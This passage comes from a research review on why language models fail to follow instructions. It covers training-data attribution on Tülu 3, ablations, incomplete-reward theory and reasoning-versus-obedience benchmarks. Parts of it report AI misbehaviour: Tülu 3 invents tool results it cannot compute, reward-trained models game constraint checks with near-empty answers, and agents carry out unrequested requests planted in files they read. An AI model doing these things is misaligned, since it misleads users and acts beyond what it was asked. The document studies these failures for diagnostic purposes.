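3. For each phrase, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses.
4. TURF looks up the prompts that those responses answered and counts how often each group of prompt descriptions appears.
5. Among the features of the failed prompt, the one whose group has the highest count is the suspected cue.

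For the merge sort request, the group for prompts that mention a programming concept appeared 847 times in 1,000. Programming vocabulary may therefore trigger code so strongly that the instruction "no code" has little effect.

In a less obvious case, SURF found that Tülu 3 wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal vocabulary. TURF matched the code to prompts with "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with a count of 831 in 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. A model trained on this data could easily learn to associate "elucidate" with requests for code.

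The count has to be compared with a baseline. If 5% of all training prompts were formal, the 83% among the code examples would be nearly seventeen times the overall rate, but if 80% were formal, it would be barely higher. The figure for "elucidate" is more informative because it shows how unevenly the word is spread across datasets. A low count can also mislead. Tülu 3 sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models, and TURF counted only 212 questions about a model's creator. But the training data contained just 220 prompts about Tülu 3's identity, so TURF had found nearly all of them.

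A search through 25,000 groups will also always rank some group first, whether or not it caused the failure. A pattern is better evidence if researchers use it to predict a behaviour before training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did this with preference data in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They measured which features of the model's activations were more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, predicted which features would increase, and then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes. Predictions about how the model would respond to particular kinds of prompt accounted for only 58%.

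### LaTeX and invented tool results

Researchers can test a suspected cue by adding it to prompts that lack it, which requires no retraining. Murray and colleagues did this with LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas.

One mathematics dataset makes up 6.8% of Tülu 3's fine-tuning mix. LaTeX appears in 23% of the dataset's prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets, and 65% of its responses use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates these responses, it writes a program and then makes up the result.

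The researchers added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions from another collection without changing their meaning. Tülu 3's use of SymPy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the results it invented were often wrong. A low score on the LaTeX version would underestimate the model's mathematical ability, since it solved more of the same problems in plain text.

This experiment shows that LaTeX triggers the behaviour, but not that the model learned it from the suspected dataset. Llama 3.1 could have picked up the association in pretraining, where LaTeX and Python often occur in the same technical documents. Testing a model with different training data helps distinguish between these explanations. When the researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction examples, Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. The same rewriting barely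 affected Qwen2-7B. Tülu 3's own training is therefore the likely cause, though the two models also differ in their pretraining.

### Retraining on changed examples

The best evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers remove or change part of the training data and retrain the model. Murray and colleagues did this to investigate a fault that made Tülu 3 deny true facts.

One dataset in Tülu 3's fine-tuning mix has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to challenge users instead of agreeing with everything. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they didn't, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the example responses say that the person did not invent it. These prompts are only about one in 3,800 examples in the whole mix, but they were enough to make Tülu 3 deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when asked for the date.

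The researchers trained a series of models, varying the number of these false-invention examples and the number of new examples in which the question was sound and the response answered it. The models denied fewer true inventions when the data had fewer false-invention examples or more sound ones. All of them still rejected more than 90% of the false inventions, so they kept the behaviour that the dataset was meant to teach. Leaving out the rest of the 11,000 prompts also lowered the rate of denials, which suggests that training the models to contradict users in general had made them more likely to deny true inventions.

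The ablation is stronger evidence than the correlation because the correlation has other possible explanations. The model could have learned the habit in pretraining, with the 250 examples merely resembling it. It could also have been responding to something that tends to accompany invention questions, such as their shortness. In the ablation, the researchers changed the examples but kept the same pretrained model and test questions, and the denials changed with the examples.

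Removing examples also avoids the main objection to brief retraining, since taking away 250 examples can't teach a model who invented the lightning rod. If the denials then stop, the model must already have been able to accept the true fact, and the examples were getting in the way. (Adding sound examples doesn't have this advantage, since they could teach something new.)

Tülu 3 often ended its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a habit that allowed an even cleaner test. More than 100,000 training examples were problems of this kind, and 93% of their responses contained the phrase. When the researchers deleted the phrase but kept the problems and solutions, the retrained model never used it. When they mixed edited and unedited responses, the model's use of the phrase varied with the proportions. Pretraining can't have been the cause, because removing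 the phrase from the later training data eliminated the habit.

The denials also show a danger in testing failures by changing the prompt. Putting other exchanges before an invention question made Tülu 3 less likely to deny a true fact, even when those exchanges were random or themselves false-invention examples. Murray and colleagues think the extra text made the prompt less like the short questions in the training data. So if a longer, clearer prompt fixes a failure, the reason may be the added length rather than the clarity. A researcher can check by adding irrelevant text of the same length to the original prompt.

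### When removing examples changes nothing

A similar experiment can fail to change a model's behaviour. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a version of Ai2's OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples. The model had already been through mid-training, a late part of pretraining that uses more mathematics, code and instructions. They used several methods to score how likely each example was to encourage a behaviour, then removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again. For nearly every behaviour, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random.

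The fine-tuned model often told upset users that their feelings were valid. Only about 0.2% of the training examples contained such wording, yet removing the 10% of examples most suspected of causing this behaviour didn't make it less common. Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either. Training only on coding problems still produced most of the behaviours, though bold text and validation were less common. Refusals of harmful requests, by contrast, didn't increase after training on coding problems alone, and removing the right examples reduced them.

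The scoring methods themselves seem to work, at least when a fault comes from a distinct set of bad examples. To test them, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave on other topics too, with 6,000 harmless ones. Removing the half that a judge model picked out cut the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero, while removing a random half cut it only to 13.9%.

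Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the other behaviours were already in the model before fine-tuning. OLMo 3's mid-training data included Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, which contains many answers in the usual assistant style. Fine-tuning on almost anything that looks like an assistant's work may bring out that whole style, including bold text. Their experiment was small, updating only a limited set of added parameters on 1% of the full dataset, and the result for bold text especially needs replication. But if they are right, the model may still use bullet points when told not to, even if a developer deletes every bulleted list from the fine-tuning data.

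Replacing answers in the training data can prevent a failure when removing them doesn't. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, published in June 2026, studied Gemini's habit of doubting that the year is 2026 when asked to summarise a document from that year. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of OLMo's prompts. The resulting model had the habit when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from OLMo's original data.

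They then looked at the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for only these prompts was enough to produce the habit, and using OLMo's answers for them while keeping Gemini's everywhere else removed it. Dropping the 734 prompts altogether left the habit almost unchanged. Evidently the remaining Gemini answers could teach the habit on their own, but not when combined with a few hundred answers that lacked it.

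If removing suspect examples doesn't fix a behaviour, the training data may therefore still be the cause. The cause may be spread over thousands of examples, or the remaining examples may encourage the same behaviour more weakly. Replacement also worked better than removal with preference data for OLMo 2. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that removing suspect pairs reduced an unwanted behaviour by 63% and swapping their labels reduced it by 78%. Murray and colleagues' sound invention questions worked similarly, by showing the model what to do instead.

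A successful change can still be too broad to identify the exact cause. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning one type of formatting at a time, such as bold text, tables or emojis. Most of their methods also reduced other types, so a drop in tables after an intervention on bold text doesn't mean that bold text caused the tables. When they tried to prevent flattering answers to physics questions, the reduction wasn't statistically significant, perhaps because flattery on physics was closely linked to flattery in general.

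### Instructions that training never covered

Gaps in training data can also cause failures. IFEval has only 25 types of instruction, and developers often generate training examples from the same types. A high score may therefore reflect practice on those types rather than a general ability to follow precise instructions.

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested models on IFBench, which has 58 new types of instruction that a program can check. One requires the response to contain two statements for every question, and another requires every *N*th word to be in French. Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4% on the older IFEval benchmark and 28.9% on IFBench. Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B, both recent models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the familiar instructions.

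The gap alone doesn't establish that familiarity with the instructions caused it, because IFBench's instructions were deliberately chosen to be difficult. Keeping a ratio of statements to questions is harder than avoiding commas, even for someone who has practised neither. A fair test would be to train one copy of a model on the easier set and another copy on IFBench's instructions, then test both copies on both sets. Each copy would do best on its own set if familiarity mattered most, whereas both would do worse on IFBench if difficulty mattered most.

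One of their experiments does hold difficulty constant. They trained models by reinforcement learning on IFEval's instruction types and changed only the numbers. For instance, for a limit on the number of sentences, training used values from 20 to 40 and the test used values from 1 to 20. These models consistently scored lower than models trained on the test's range, while models trained on a wider range that included it did as well or better. The test was the same each time, so the difference came from what the training covered.

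Broader training also helped with instructions that the model had never practised. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more types of instruction for training, none of which appear in IFBench, and combined them with IFEval's. Training a version of Tülu 3 from before its final training stage on this combined set raised its IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. The IFBench score improved much more on instructions about words (from 7.0% to 48.1%) than on those about counting (from 45.3% to 53.1%).

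The retrained Tülu 3 still failed more than half of IFBench, scoring 44.6%, but a fixed limit on 8-billion-parameter networks is unlikely to be the reason. The original Llama 3.1 8B, from which Ai2 had built Tülu 3, received the same kind of training and reasoned before answering. It scored lower than the retrained Tülu 3 on IFEval, at 88.2%, but higher on IFBench, at 54.1%. Both models had the same pretraining, so the underlying network could do better than 44.6%. The room to reason may have made the difference, or Tülu 3's earlier fine-tuning may have made it less flexible.

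The failures on unseen instructions are partly a data problem, because the data didn't teach a general enough skill. Pyatkin and colleagues typically used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts to improve that skill, whereas removing a few hundred examples helped with the invention questions, where the data had taught a false cue. Because the repair took so many prompts, "capability limit" is a fair description of the original Tülu 3's trouble with unseen instructions. The reward used in this training also led the model to put the checkable instruction ahead of the user's actual request.

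Even IFBench covers a narrow range of instructions. *LIFT* (2026), a later benchmark, points out that IFBench's instructions apply to the whole response. It adds instructions that apply to only part of a response, requirements about content, and a set of training data. A model could do well on IFBench and still fail when a user forbids bullet points in the summary but wants them everywhere else.

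### Closed data and later training

TURF needs a model's training data, which the companies behind the most widely used models don't publish. Haiku's denial of correct sums closely resembles Tülu 3's denial of true inventions, and the cause could well be examples meant to teach Haiku to correct users. But the resemblance is the only evidence for this, and only Anthropic could test it by retraining Haiku without those examples.

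Developers can investigate their own models, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows. The company traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which favoured metaphors about creatures. The habit spread to answers without that personality, and a search of the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI thinks the habit passed from reinforcement learning into this data through model-written answers. The company then both removed the reward and filtered the data, so its account can't show how much each change contributed. Searching the fine-tuning data alone would not have revealed that the habit began with the reward.

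TURF has this limitation because it searches only the supervised examples. Murray and colleagues argue that searching those examples is often enough because habits learned from them tend to survive later training. They measured several of Tülu 3's habits after supervised fine-tuning, after training on preference pairs, and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The habits generally persisted, though they grew stronger in some cases and weaker in others, and the researchers found no way to predict which. Their ablations stopped after supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of each repair would survive the later stages.

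*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, from Google DeepMind, reports a similar result in a much larger model family. Researchers gave pretrained Gemini models only the supervised part of their training and compared them with the released versions. The two behaved much alike on tests of safety, cheating and excessive refusal. The researchers warn against extending this result to other companies' models, and the goblin case is a good reason to take the warning seriously, because the reward came first there.

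## How reward-based training affects obedience

The goblin habit came from a reward that favoured something OpenAI didn't want. A reward can also cause failures by ignoring something that matters, such as whether the model followed the user's instructions. Suppose a model is being trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, and a program gives it 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. One prompt also includes the instruction "no bullet points". The model answers that prompt four times.

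| Response | Final answer | Bullet points | Reward for the answer only | Reward with 0.1 added for obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | No | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | Correct | Yes | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | Wrong | No | 0 | 0.1 |
| D | Wrong | Yes | 0 | 0 |

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, compares each response's reward with the average for its group and makes the above-average responses more likely. With the answer-only reward, the average is 0.5, and A and B are both 0.5 above it, so training reinforces the obedient answer (A) and the disobedient one (B) equally. With the bonus, the average is 0.55, so A is 0.55 above it and B is 0.45 above it. Training still reinforces B for being correct, but it reinforces A more, so A should become the usual response over many rounds.

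*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) calls a model that takes advantage of such an omission a "clever slacker" and formally states when this can happen. Let *R*_train be the reward used in training and *R*_missing the part it omits, so that the reward people want is *R*_true = *R*_train + *R*_missing. A policy that is optimal for *R*_train falls short of the best for *R*_true if it sometimes reaches a point where one of the best actions under *R*_train would earn more of the missing reward than the policy earns on average. A model that gives A and B equally often meets this condition, because it earns 0.05 of the missing reward on average and A alone would earn 0.1.

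The proof, like Shin's theorem about rewards that ignore actions, shows that an incomplete reward permits disobedience, but not that it causes any. If the equal reward for obeying and disobeying were the only factor, an obedient model would stay about as obedient as before, apart from random drift. Xu explains the decline by saying that the model does whatever is easiest, which assumes that disobeying is easier than obeying.

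Rewarding only correct answers can train a model to disobey an instruction when disobeying makes the problem easier. Suppose a model is told not to use bullet points, but solves the problem 80% of the time with them and 70% without. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.80 for disobeying and 0.70 for obeying, so training favours bullet points. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for obeying makes the averages equal, while a bonus of 0.2 raises the average for obeying to 0.90. The bonus must therefore be larger than the accuracy lost by obeying. But if it is above 1, a wrong answer that obeys the instruction gets a higher reward than a correct answer that doesn't.

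### How a small bonus changes behaviour

Xu also proves that when two actions tie exactly, a bonus of any size can make one of them strictly better. A tiny change in the reward can therefore make the best policy jump from one behaviour to another, which is the "cliff" in the title. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards variety, makes the jump smoother. If the entropy bonus has weight α, the best policy chooses each response with probability proportional to exp(reward/α). Response A, whose reward is 0.1 higher than B's, is then exp(0.1/α) times as likely as B, which is 2.7 times for α = 0.1 and 148 times for α = 0.02.

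Xu gives the practical example of an experiment in which Aggarwal and Welleck trained models to reason for a number of tokens given in the prompt. A correct answer earned 1 point, and each token above or below the target reduced the reward by 0.0003. A correct answer that missed the target by 500 tokens therefore earned 0.85. The models learned to control the length of their reasoning and solved more problems than a baseline with a hard token limit.

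Training the model to obey a length instruction seems to have done little to make it obey other instructions. On MathIF, a benchmark of constraints on mathematical answers, each of the two versions of the length-trained model followed all the constraints in 19.76% of prompts. The DeepSeek model that Xu gives as their base did so in 17.14%, and with 420 prompts the difference could easily be due to chance.

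### The MathIF training experiment

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced MathIF in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* to test whether training for reasoning makes models less obedient. They took problems ranging from primary-school arithmetic to competition mathematics and added one, two or three constraints that a program can check, such as "no commas", "fewer than 500 words" or a fixed closing sentence. Of the 23 open reasoning models they tested, Qwen3-14B did best, following all the constraints in 50.71% of prompts. These low scores are for models available in the first half of 2025.

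The more useful part of the study is a training experiment on four Qwen2.5 models, two general and two specialised in mathematics. The training set had about 40,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, Fu and colleagues had a stronger model, QwQ-32B, write long solutions and kept about 18,000 that were correct and not too long. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. One variant added 0.1 to the reward when the model put its reasoning between special markers.

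The table gives the percentage of MathIF prompts in which a model followed every constraint, and its average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Measure | Before | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then RL | RL only | RL with marker bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Constraints | 10.00 | 7.86 | 7.86 | 9.52 | 10.95 |
| | Mathematics | 1.21 | 4.20 | 12.54 | 14.58 | 11.17 |
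| Qwen2.5-7B | Constraints | 15.95 | 7.86 | 7.62 | 10.48 | 14.52 |
| | Mathematics | 13.59 | 23.10 | 32.82 | 28.39 | 24.80 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Constraints | 9.28 | 7.86 | 7.14 | 8.33 | 7.62 |
| | Mathematics | 18.91 | 14.39 | 24.71 | 24.88 | 23.95 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Constraints | 9.76 | 8.09 | 8.57 | 7.85 | 7.86 |
| | Mathematics | 20.68 | 29.11 | 40.65 | 32.61 | 32.66 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning improves problem-solving but makes models less obedient. Xu cites the results for reinforcement learning alone as direct support for the theory of incomplete rewards. Both claims are stronger than the numbers justify.

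Most of the declines are tiny. After reinforcement learning alone, the four models followed all the constraints in 2, 23, 4 and 8 fewer of the 420 prompts, and only the drop of 23, in Qwen2.5-7B, is clearly more than chance. The other three models had followed all the constraints in at most a tenth of the prompts before this training, so their scores could not fall much.

Fine-tuning also harmed instruction-following at least as much as reinforcement learning did in three of the four models. Qwen2.5-7B fell to 7.86% after imitating QwQ's solutions, compared with 10.48% after reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning used no reward, so an incomplete reward can't explain that loss. It is more likely a data failure, because the examples taught the model to write long solutions to mathematics problems.

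Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points in every model and changed the number of prompts on which each model followed the constraints by at most three. This is roughly what we would expect if the reward scored obedient and disobedient answers equally. However, the fine-tuned models already followed the constraints so rarely that a further decline would have been hard to see.

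### Why checkpoints are better evidence than products

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Checkpoints from just before and just after a training stage share the same architecture and earlier training, so that stage is the likely source of any difference in their test results. Differences between two companies' products are harder to attribute to one stage because the products differ in many other ways.

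Tripathi and colleagues tested 13 products and concluded that reasoning models consistently follow business instructions better. GPT-5, a reasoning model, did have the fewest violations. But DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, had 1,061, more than Claude Sonnet 4 with its reasoning switched off (731) or GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode (782). These totals can't show what reasoning contributed. Their comparison of Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without reasoning is more informative. It had 1,202 violations without reasoning and 1,094 with it.

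Comparing two models from the same family can also mislead. Fu and colleagues begin with a chart in which reasoning models score lower on IFEval than ordinary assistants built on the same pretrained models. But the assistants had extra training in following instructions, and the reasoning models may have had less of it. If so, the reasoning models could score lower without having lost any ability to follow instructions.

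*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) shows how large this error can be for a different trait, "warm restraint". Its researchers tested 11 models with reasoning on and off. Three were significantly better with reasoning on, and none were significantly worse. The only large declines appeared in comparisons between separately trained reasoning and chat models.

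Even a checkpoint comparison can confuse two effects of training a model to reason. Obedience could fall because training changed the network or because the model now usually writes a long reasoning trace before answering. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studies how varied models' answers are, but its design separates these two effects. It tests Olmo 3 reasoning checkpoints normally and again with an empty reasoning block inserted, so that they answer directly.

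Suppose a model obeys 60% of instructions before reward-based training. Afterwards, it obeys 57% with reasoning suppressed and 50% with reasoning. Training would then account for 3 points of the loss and reasoning for 7. This split is approximate, because a model trained to reason may do unusually badly when it can't reason.

### Harm from reasoning at length

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of reasoning without retraining the models. The researchers tested 15 models available by early 2025 on IFEval and on ComplexBench, which has 1,150 prompts whose constraints depend on one another. Each model answered once normally and once with a request to reason step by step first. Reasoning lowered the scores of 13 of 14 models on IFEval and of all models on ComplexBench. On IFEval, Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6%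 to 90.2%.

Each pair of scores comes from one network, so differences in training can't explain the gap between them. But the request to reason could explain it, because it is an extra instruction. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) avoids this problem by using some models' built-in switch to turn reasoning on or off, so the wording of the task stays the same.

Li and colleagues read the cases where reasoning changed the result. Reasoning helped with structure and unusual wording, such as producing valid JSON or using exactly 15 capitalised words. It hurt when the model focused on the content and missed a simple limit, or added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

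Li and colleagues also measured how much attention the network gave to the words of the constraints while writing its answer. (Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens.) In Qwen2.5-1.5B, attention to the constraints was usually lower after reasoning, and the drop was larger on average where reasoning had made the answer less obedient. Low attention may have caused those failures, but they didn't raise it to test this.

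They tried four remedies:

- *Worked examples.* The prompt included a few corrected answers. This helped some models but lowered Llama 3 8B from 59.0% to 36.8% on IFEval.
- *Self-reflection.* The model reviewed its answer and could revise it. This helped 11 of 14 models on IFEval and hurt 10 of 14 on ComplexBench.
- *Self-selection.* The model decided whether a prompt needed reasoning. It tended to choose reasoning too often.
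- *A separate classifier.* A second model, trained for each model under test, predicted whether reasoning would help. This recovered some of the lost accuracy in nearly all cases.

Li and colleagues rate the last remedy, the classifier, highest overall, but on IFEval, ten of the 13 models in their table scored higher with no request to reason than with the classifier. Many of those differences are small, and the classifier's scores come from only half the prompts. Still, for a short list of simple constraints, leaving out the request would have worked about as well for most of these models. Self-reflection helped some of them more. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.3% with self-reflection and 63.6% without reasoning, so it could follow many instructions it had been breaking.

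Studies disagree about whether the length of the reasoning affects obedience. Li and colleagues found no meaningful link between the two. Fu and colleagues found that longer reasoning traces were associated with more broken constraints, but hard problems could produce both. To test whether length itself matters, they lengthened the traces of one small DeepSeek model by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. The more often they did this, the fewer constraints the model followed. The two results may differ because reasoning models write much longer traces than ordinary models prompted to think step by step.

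In another test, Fu and colleagues repeated the constraints at the end of the trace, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B then followed all of them in 59.29% of prompts instead of 43.81%, or 65 more out of 420, but it solved 26 fewer problems. The network hadn't changed, so it already had the ability to follow the constraints more often.

### Reasoning models that obey better

In other tests from 2025, reasoning often helped. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from the Chinese institute BAAI, tested each model four times on 57 newly edited prompts with checkable instructions. GPT-5's score rose steadily with the amount of reasoning, from 70.2% at the minimal setting to 88.6% at the highest. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 62.7% to 75.9% with reasoning on. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 75.0% to 70.6%, a difference of two or three prompts.

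Several reasoning models scored slightly lower than their non-reasoning versions in conversations where an instruction from the first message still applied several messages later. BAAI's researchers read some of the reasoning traces from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models and found that the models usually recalled the original constraints but then broke them in their answers. In Kariyappa and Suh's terms, these were realisation failures.

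Reasoning also raised the overall scores of the models compared on *Inverse IFEval*, so reasoning at length doesn't reduce obedience in general. OpenAI may have rewarded instruction-following while training GPT-5 to reason, which would fit the theory of incomplete rewards. It hasn't published enough about the training to confirm this.

### Checkpoint comparisons from 2026

The closest successor to the MathIF experiment gives a different result. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for correct mathematical answers only, then ran each IFEval prompt 32 times. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the average success rate rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts with at least one success fell by 9.8 points. The same pattern appeared in the other model and on IFBench.

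The average success rate can rise while the number of prompts the model can follow at all falls, because the rates for individual prompts moved towards 0% or 100%. For example, a model might follow each of ten prompts half the time before training, then always follow six of them and never follow the other four. Its average would rise from 50% to 60%, but the number of prompts it can follow at all would drop from ten to six.

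When reward-based training makes a model stop following an instruction altogether, the failure becomes harder to repair and to diagnose. GRPO learns from differences within a group of responses, so if all the responses to a prompt fail, there is nothing to reinforce. A model that fails an instruction in 32 tries out of 32 may also look incapable of following it, even if an earlier checkpoint sometimes did.

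Wei and colleagues also trained the models in the opposite direction, rewarding only compliance with checkable constraints. The models became worse at mathematics, and their responses increasingly began with an answer instead of a derivation. By the end of training, the most likely first word of a response to a competition problem was "Answer". When the researchers forced a step-by-step opening, both models solved more problems without any retraining. Much of the drop in performance was therefore due to the new opening rather than a loss of ability.

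Training for one goal after the other didn't solve the problem. When instruction training came second, it erased much of the gain in mathematics. A penalty for moving away from the earlier checkpoint preserved that gain only when it was strong enough to limit the gains in obedience. Each setting had only one training run, on small open models, so the exact figures could change in a replication.

### Rewarding skill and obedience together

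The theory of incomplete rewards suggests rewarding both correct answers and obedience to instructions during the same training. Ren, He and colleagues did this in *Beyond the Trade-off* (August 2025), using reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its output). They mixed prompts containing one to five constraints with 4,501 mathematics problems and 1,929 science questions. A program checked constraints such as JSON format. For constraints such as imitating an author's style, they trained a reward model on the model's own answers, treating answers written with the constraint in the prompt as successes and those written without it as failures.

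The 7-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 61.7% to 71.7%, and its average on six tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 52.0%. Among those tests, its scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell by 1.3 and 2.7 points, while its score on a logic test rose by 2.4. The training may therefore have made the model slightly worse at mathematics.

In this experiment, the model still earned a reward on mathematics problems only for the right answer, and it earned rewards for following constraints on other prompts, so the setup was not quite the reward table with a bonus added. The experiment shows that one run can combine the two kinds of training, but not that the model became better at solving a problem and obeying an instruction in the same response.

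*Olmo 3* (2025) gives a larger-scale example, in which a longer run of reinforcement learning raised its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's scores on AIME, IFEval and IFBench together. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), training only on instruction-following prompts also improved mathematics. Command R7B gained 2.0 to 2.6 points on one benchmark and 3.7 to 4.3 on the 2024 AIME, though the AIME gain amounts to little more than one of the test's 30 problems. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found losses after instruction training. The difference may come from the reward, since *Soft-SVeRL* had a language model score each answer against a checklist, while Wei and colleagues used fixed programs that required an answer to meet every constraint.

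Rewarding a model only for meeting constraints ignores the quality of its answers. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found that publicly released checkpoints followed more constraints after such training but gave worse answers. Some frontier models could get full marks on benchmarks that check constraints with responses that said almost nothing. Yoon and colleagues propose adding a reward that is higher when the original model, given the request without its constraints, assigns the response a higher probability. A response that avoids commas as instructed but has no content should score poorly on this added reward.

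### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Fu and colleagues describe the tension between reasoning and obedience as inherent, partly because few responses on MathIF were both correct and obedient. Correct but disobedient responses were more common, and so were obedient but wrong ones. They interpret this pattern as models sacrificing one goal for the other.

But the same pattern appears if the two goals are unrelated. If a model solves 36% of problems and independently follows the constraints in 25% of responses, then 9% of its responses will do both, 27% will only be correct and 16% will only follow the constraints. To tell whether one goal comes at the expense of the other, we have to compare the share of responses that do both with the product of the two separate rates. Wei and colleagues published the figures needed for this comparison, from Qwen3-8B-Base checkpoints with longer training. ReasonIF,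 the second benchmark in the table, applies its constraints to the reasoning trace instead of the whole response.

| Benchmark | Training reward | Correct | Follows constraints | Both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathIF | None (starting model) | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| MathIF | Mathematics | 47.2% | 25.3% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| MathIF | Instructions | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
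| ReasonIF | None (starting model) | 46.7% | 23.9% | 10.9% | 11.2% |
| ReasonIF | Mathematics | 52.2% | 23.5% | 12.6% | 12.3% |
| ReasonIF | Instructions | 43.8% | 39.1% | 17.1% | 17.1% |

The last two columns nearly match, so there is little sign that models trade correctness against constraint-following within a response. A small trade-off could still exist without showing up, because models solve easy problems more often and also follow more constraints on them, which should raise the share of responses that do both above the product. The mathematics reward left constraint-following almost unchanged, as a tie would predict.

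Following instructions sometimes lowers a model's accuracy, but the size of the drop varies widely between models. When Fu and colleagues added constraints to their problems, the smallest DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 52.86% to 31.67%, while Qwen3-32B's only fell from 72.62% to 70.00%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B solved slightly more problems with the constraints, although it followed all of them in just 15.47% of prompts.

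Whether researchers find that training has weakened a skill also depends on which problems they test. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026), which trains models to obey instructions about the reasoning trace itself, reports that every existing method it compared sacrificed either obedience or mathematical skill. One of the fine-tuned models seemed to keep its skill on problems from the same sources as its training data, and the loss appeared only on 400 olympiad-level problems from other sources. To show that training improved obedience without weakening an existing skill, researchers therefore need to test that skill on unfamiliar problems.

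## Evidence from deployed systems

Most people who run into an instruction-following failure can't retrain the model or compare its checkpoints. What they can find out depends on what they can see, which differs greatly between users, outside evaluators and developers.

Users see a transcript of their own instructions and the model's replies. For an agent, the transcript usually also includes a log of the tools it used and the files it changed. Users rarely see the system prompt, and some products show only a summary of the reasoning trace. A user who forbids bullet points and gets them anyway can reword the request and try again, but a few tries give little evidence about the cause.

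An outside evaluator can send the same prompt hundreds of times, change one sentence in it, and run several models on the same tasks. But they can't inspect a commercial model's training examples or rewards, or confirm that the company is running the same model with the same settings as last week.

With a closed model, normally only the developer can test directly for a data failure or an optimisation failure, because it has the training data, the rewards, the checkpoints and records of what the model did during training. But the developer also has a commercial interest in the answer, and outsiders can't easily check its account.

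### Agents that do more than the user asked

Many agent benchmarks check only whether the agent reached the right end state, such as a repaired database. An agent that repairs the database and also does something nobody requested gets full marks. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) scored task completion and unrequested actions separately.

Researchers took 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which an agent works through a computer's command line, and removed a necessary piece of information from each instruction. They put that information (the cue) in a file or command output that the agent would naturally read, next to an unrelated request (the distractor). In one task, the user wants lost database records recovered. The cue is that a log file is corrupted and there are 11 records in total, and the distractor is a request to save the computer's kernel version in a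 file. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all used the cue, but only Claude ignored the distractor, describing it in its trace as "not from the user".

The scores are:

U = P(agent solves the task | it saw the cue and can solve the original version)

R = 1 − P(agent carries out the distractor | it saw the distractor)

Task alignment = U × R

Like the IFFR, U counts only tasks the agent can solve under the ordinary instruction. The table gives results as percentages for four of the ten models.

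| Model | Terminal-Bench tasks solved | Use of the cue (U) | Resistance to the distractor (R) | Task alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73 | 85 | 27 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 77 | 94 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | 75 | 12 | 9 |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31 | 72 | 52 | 37 |

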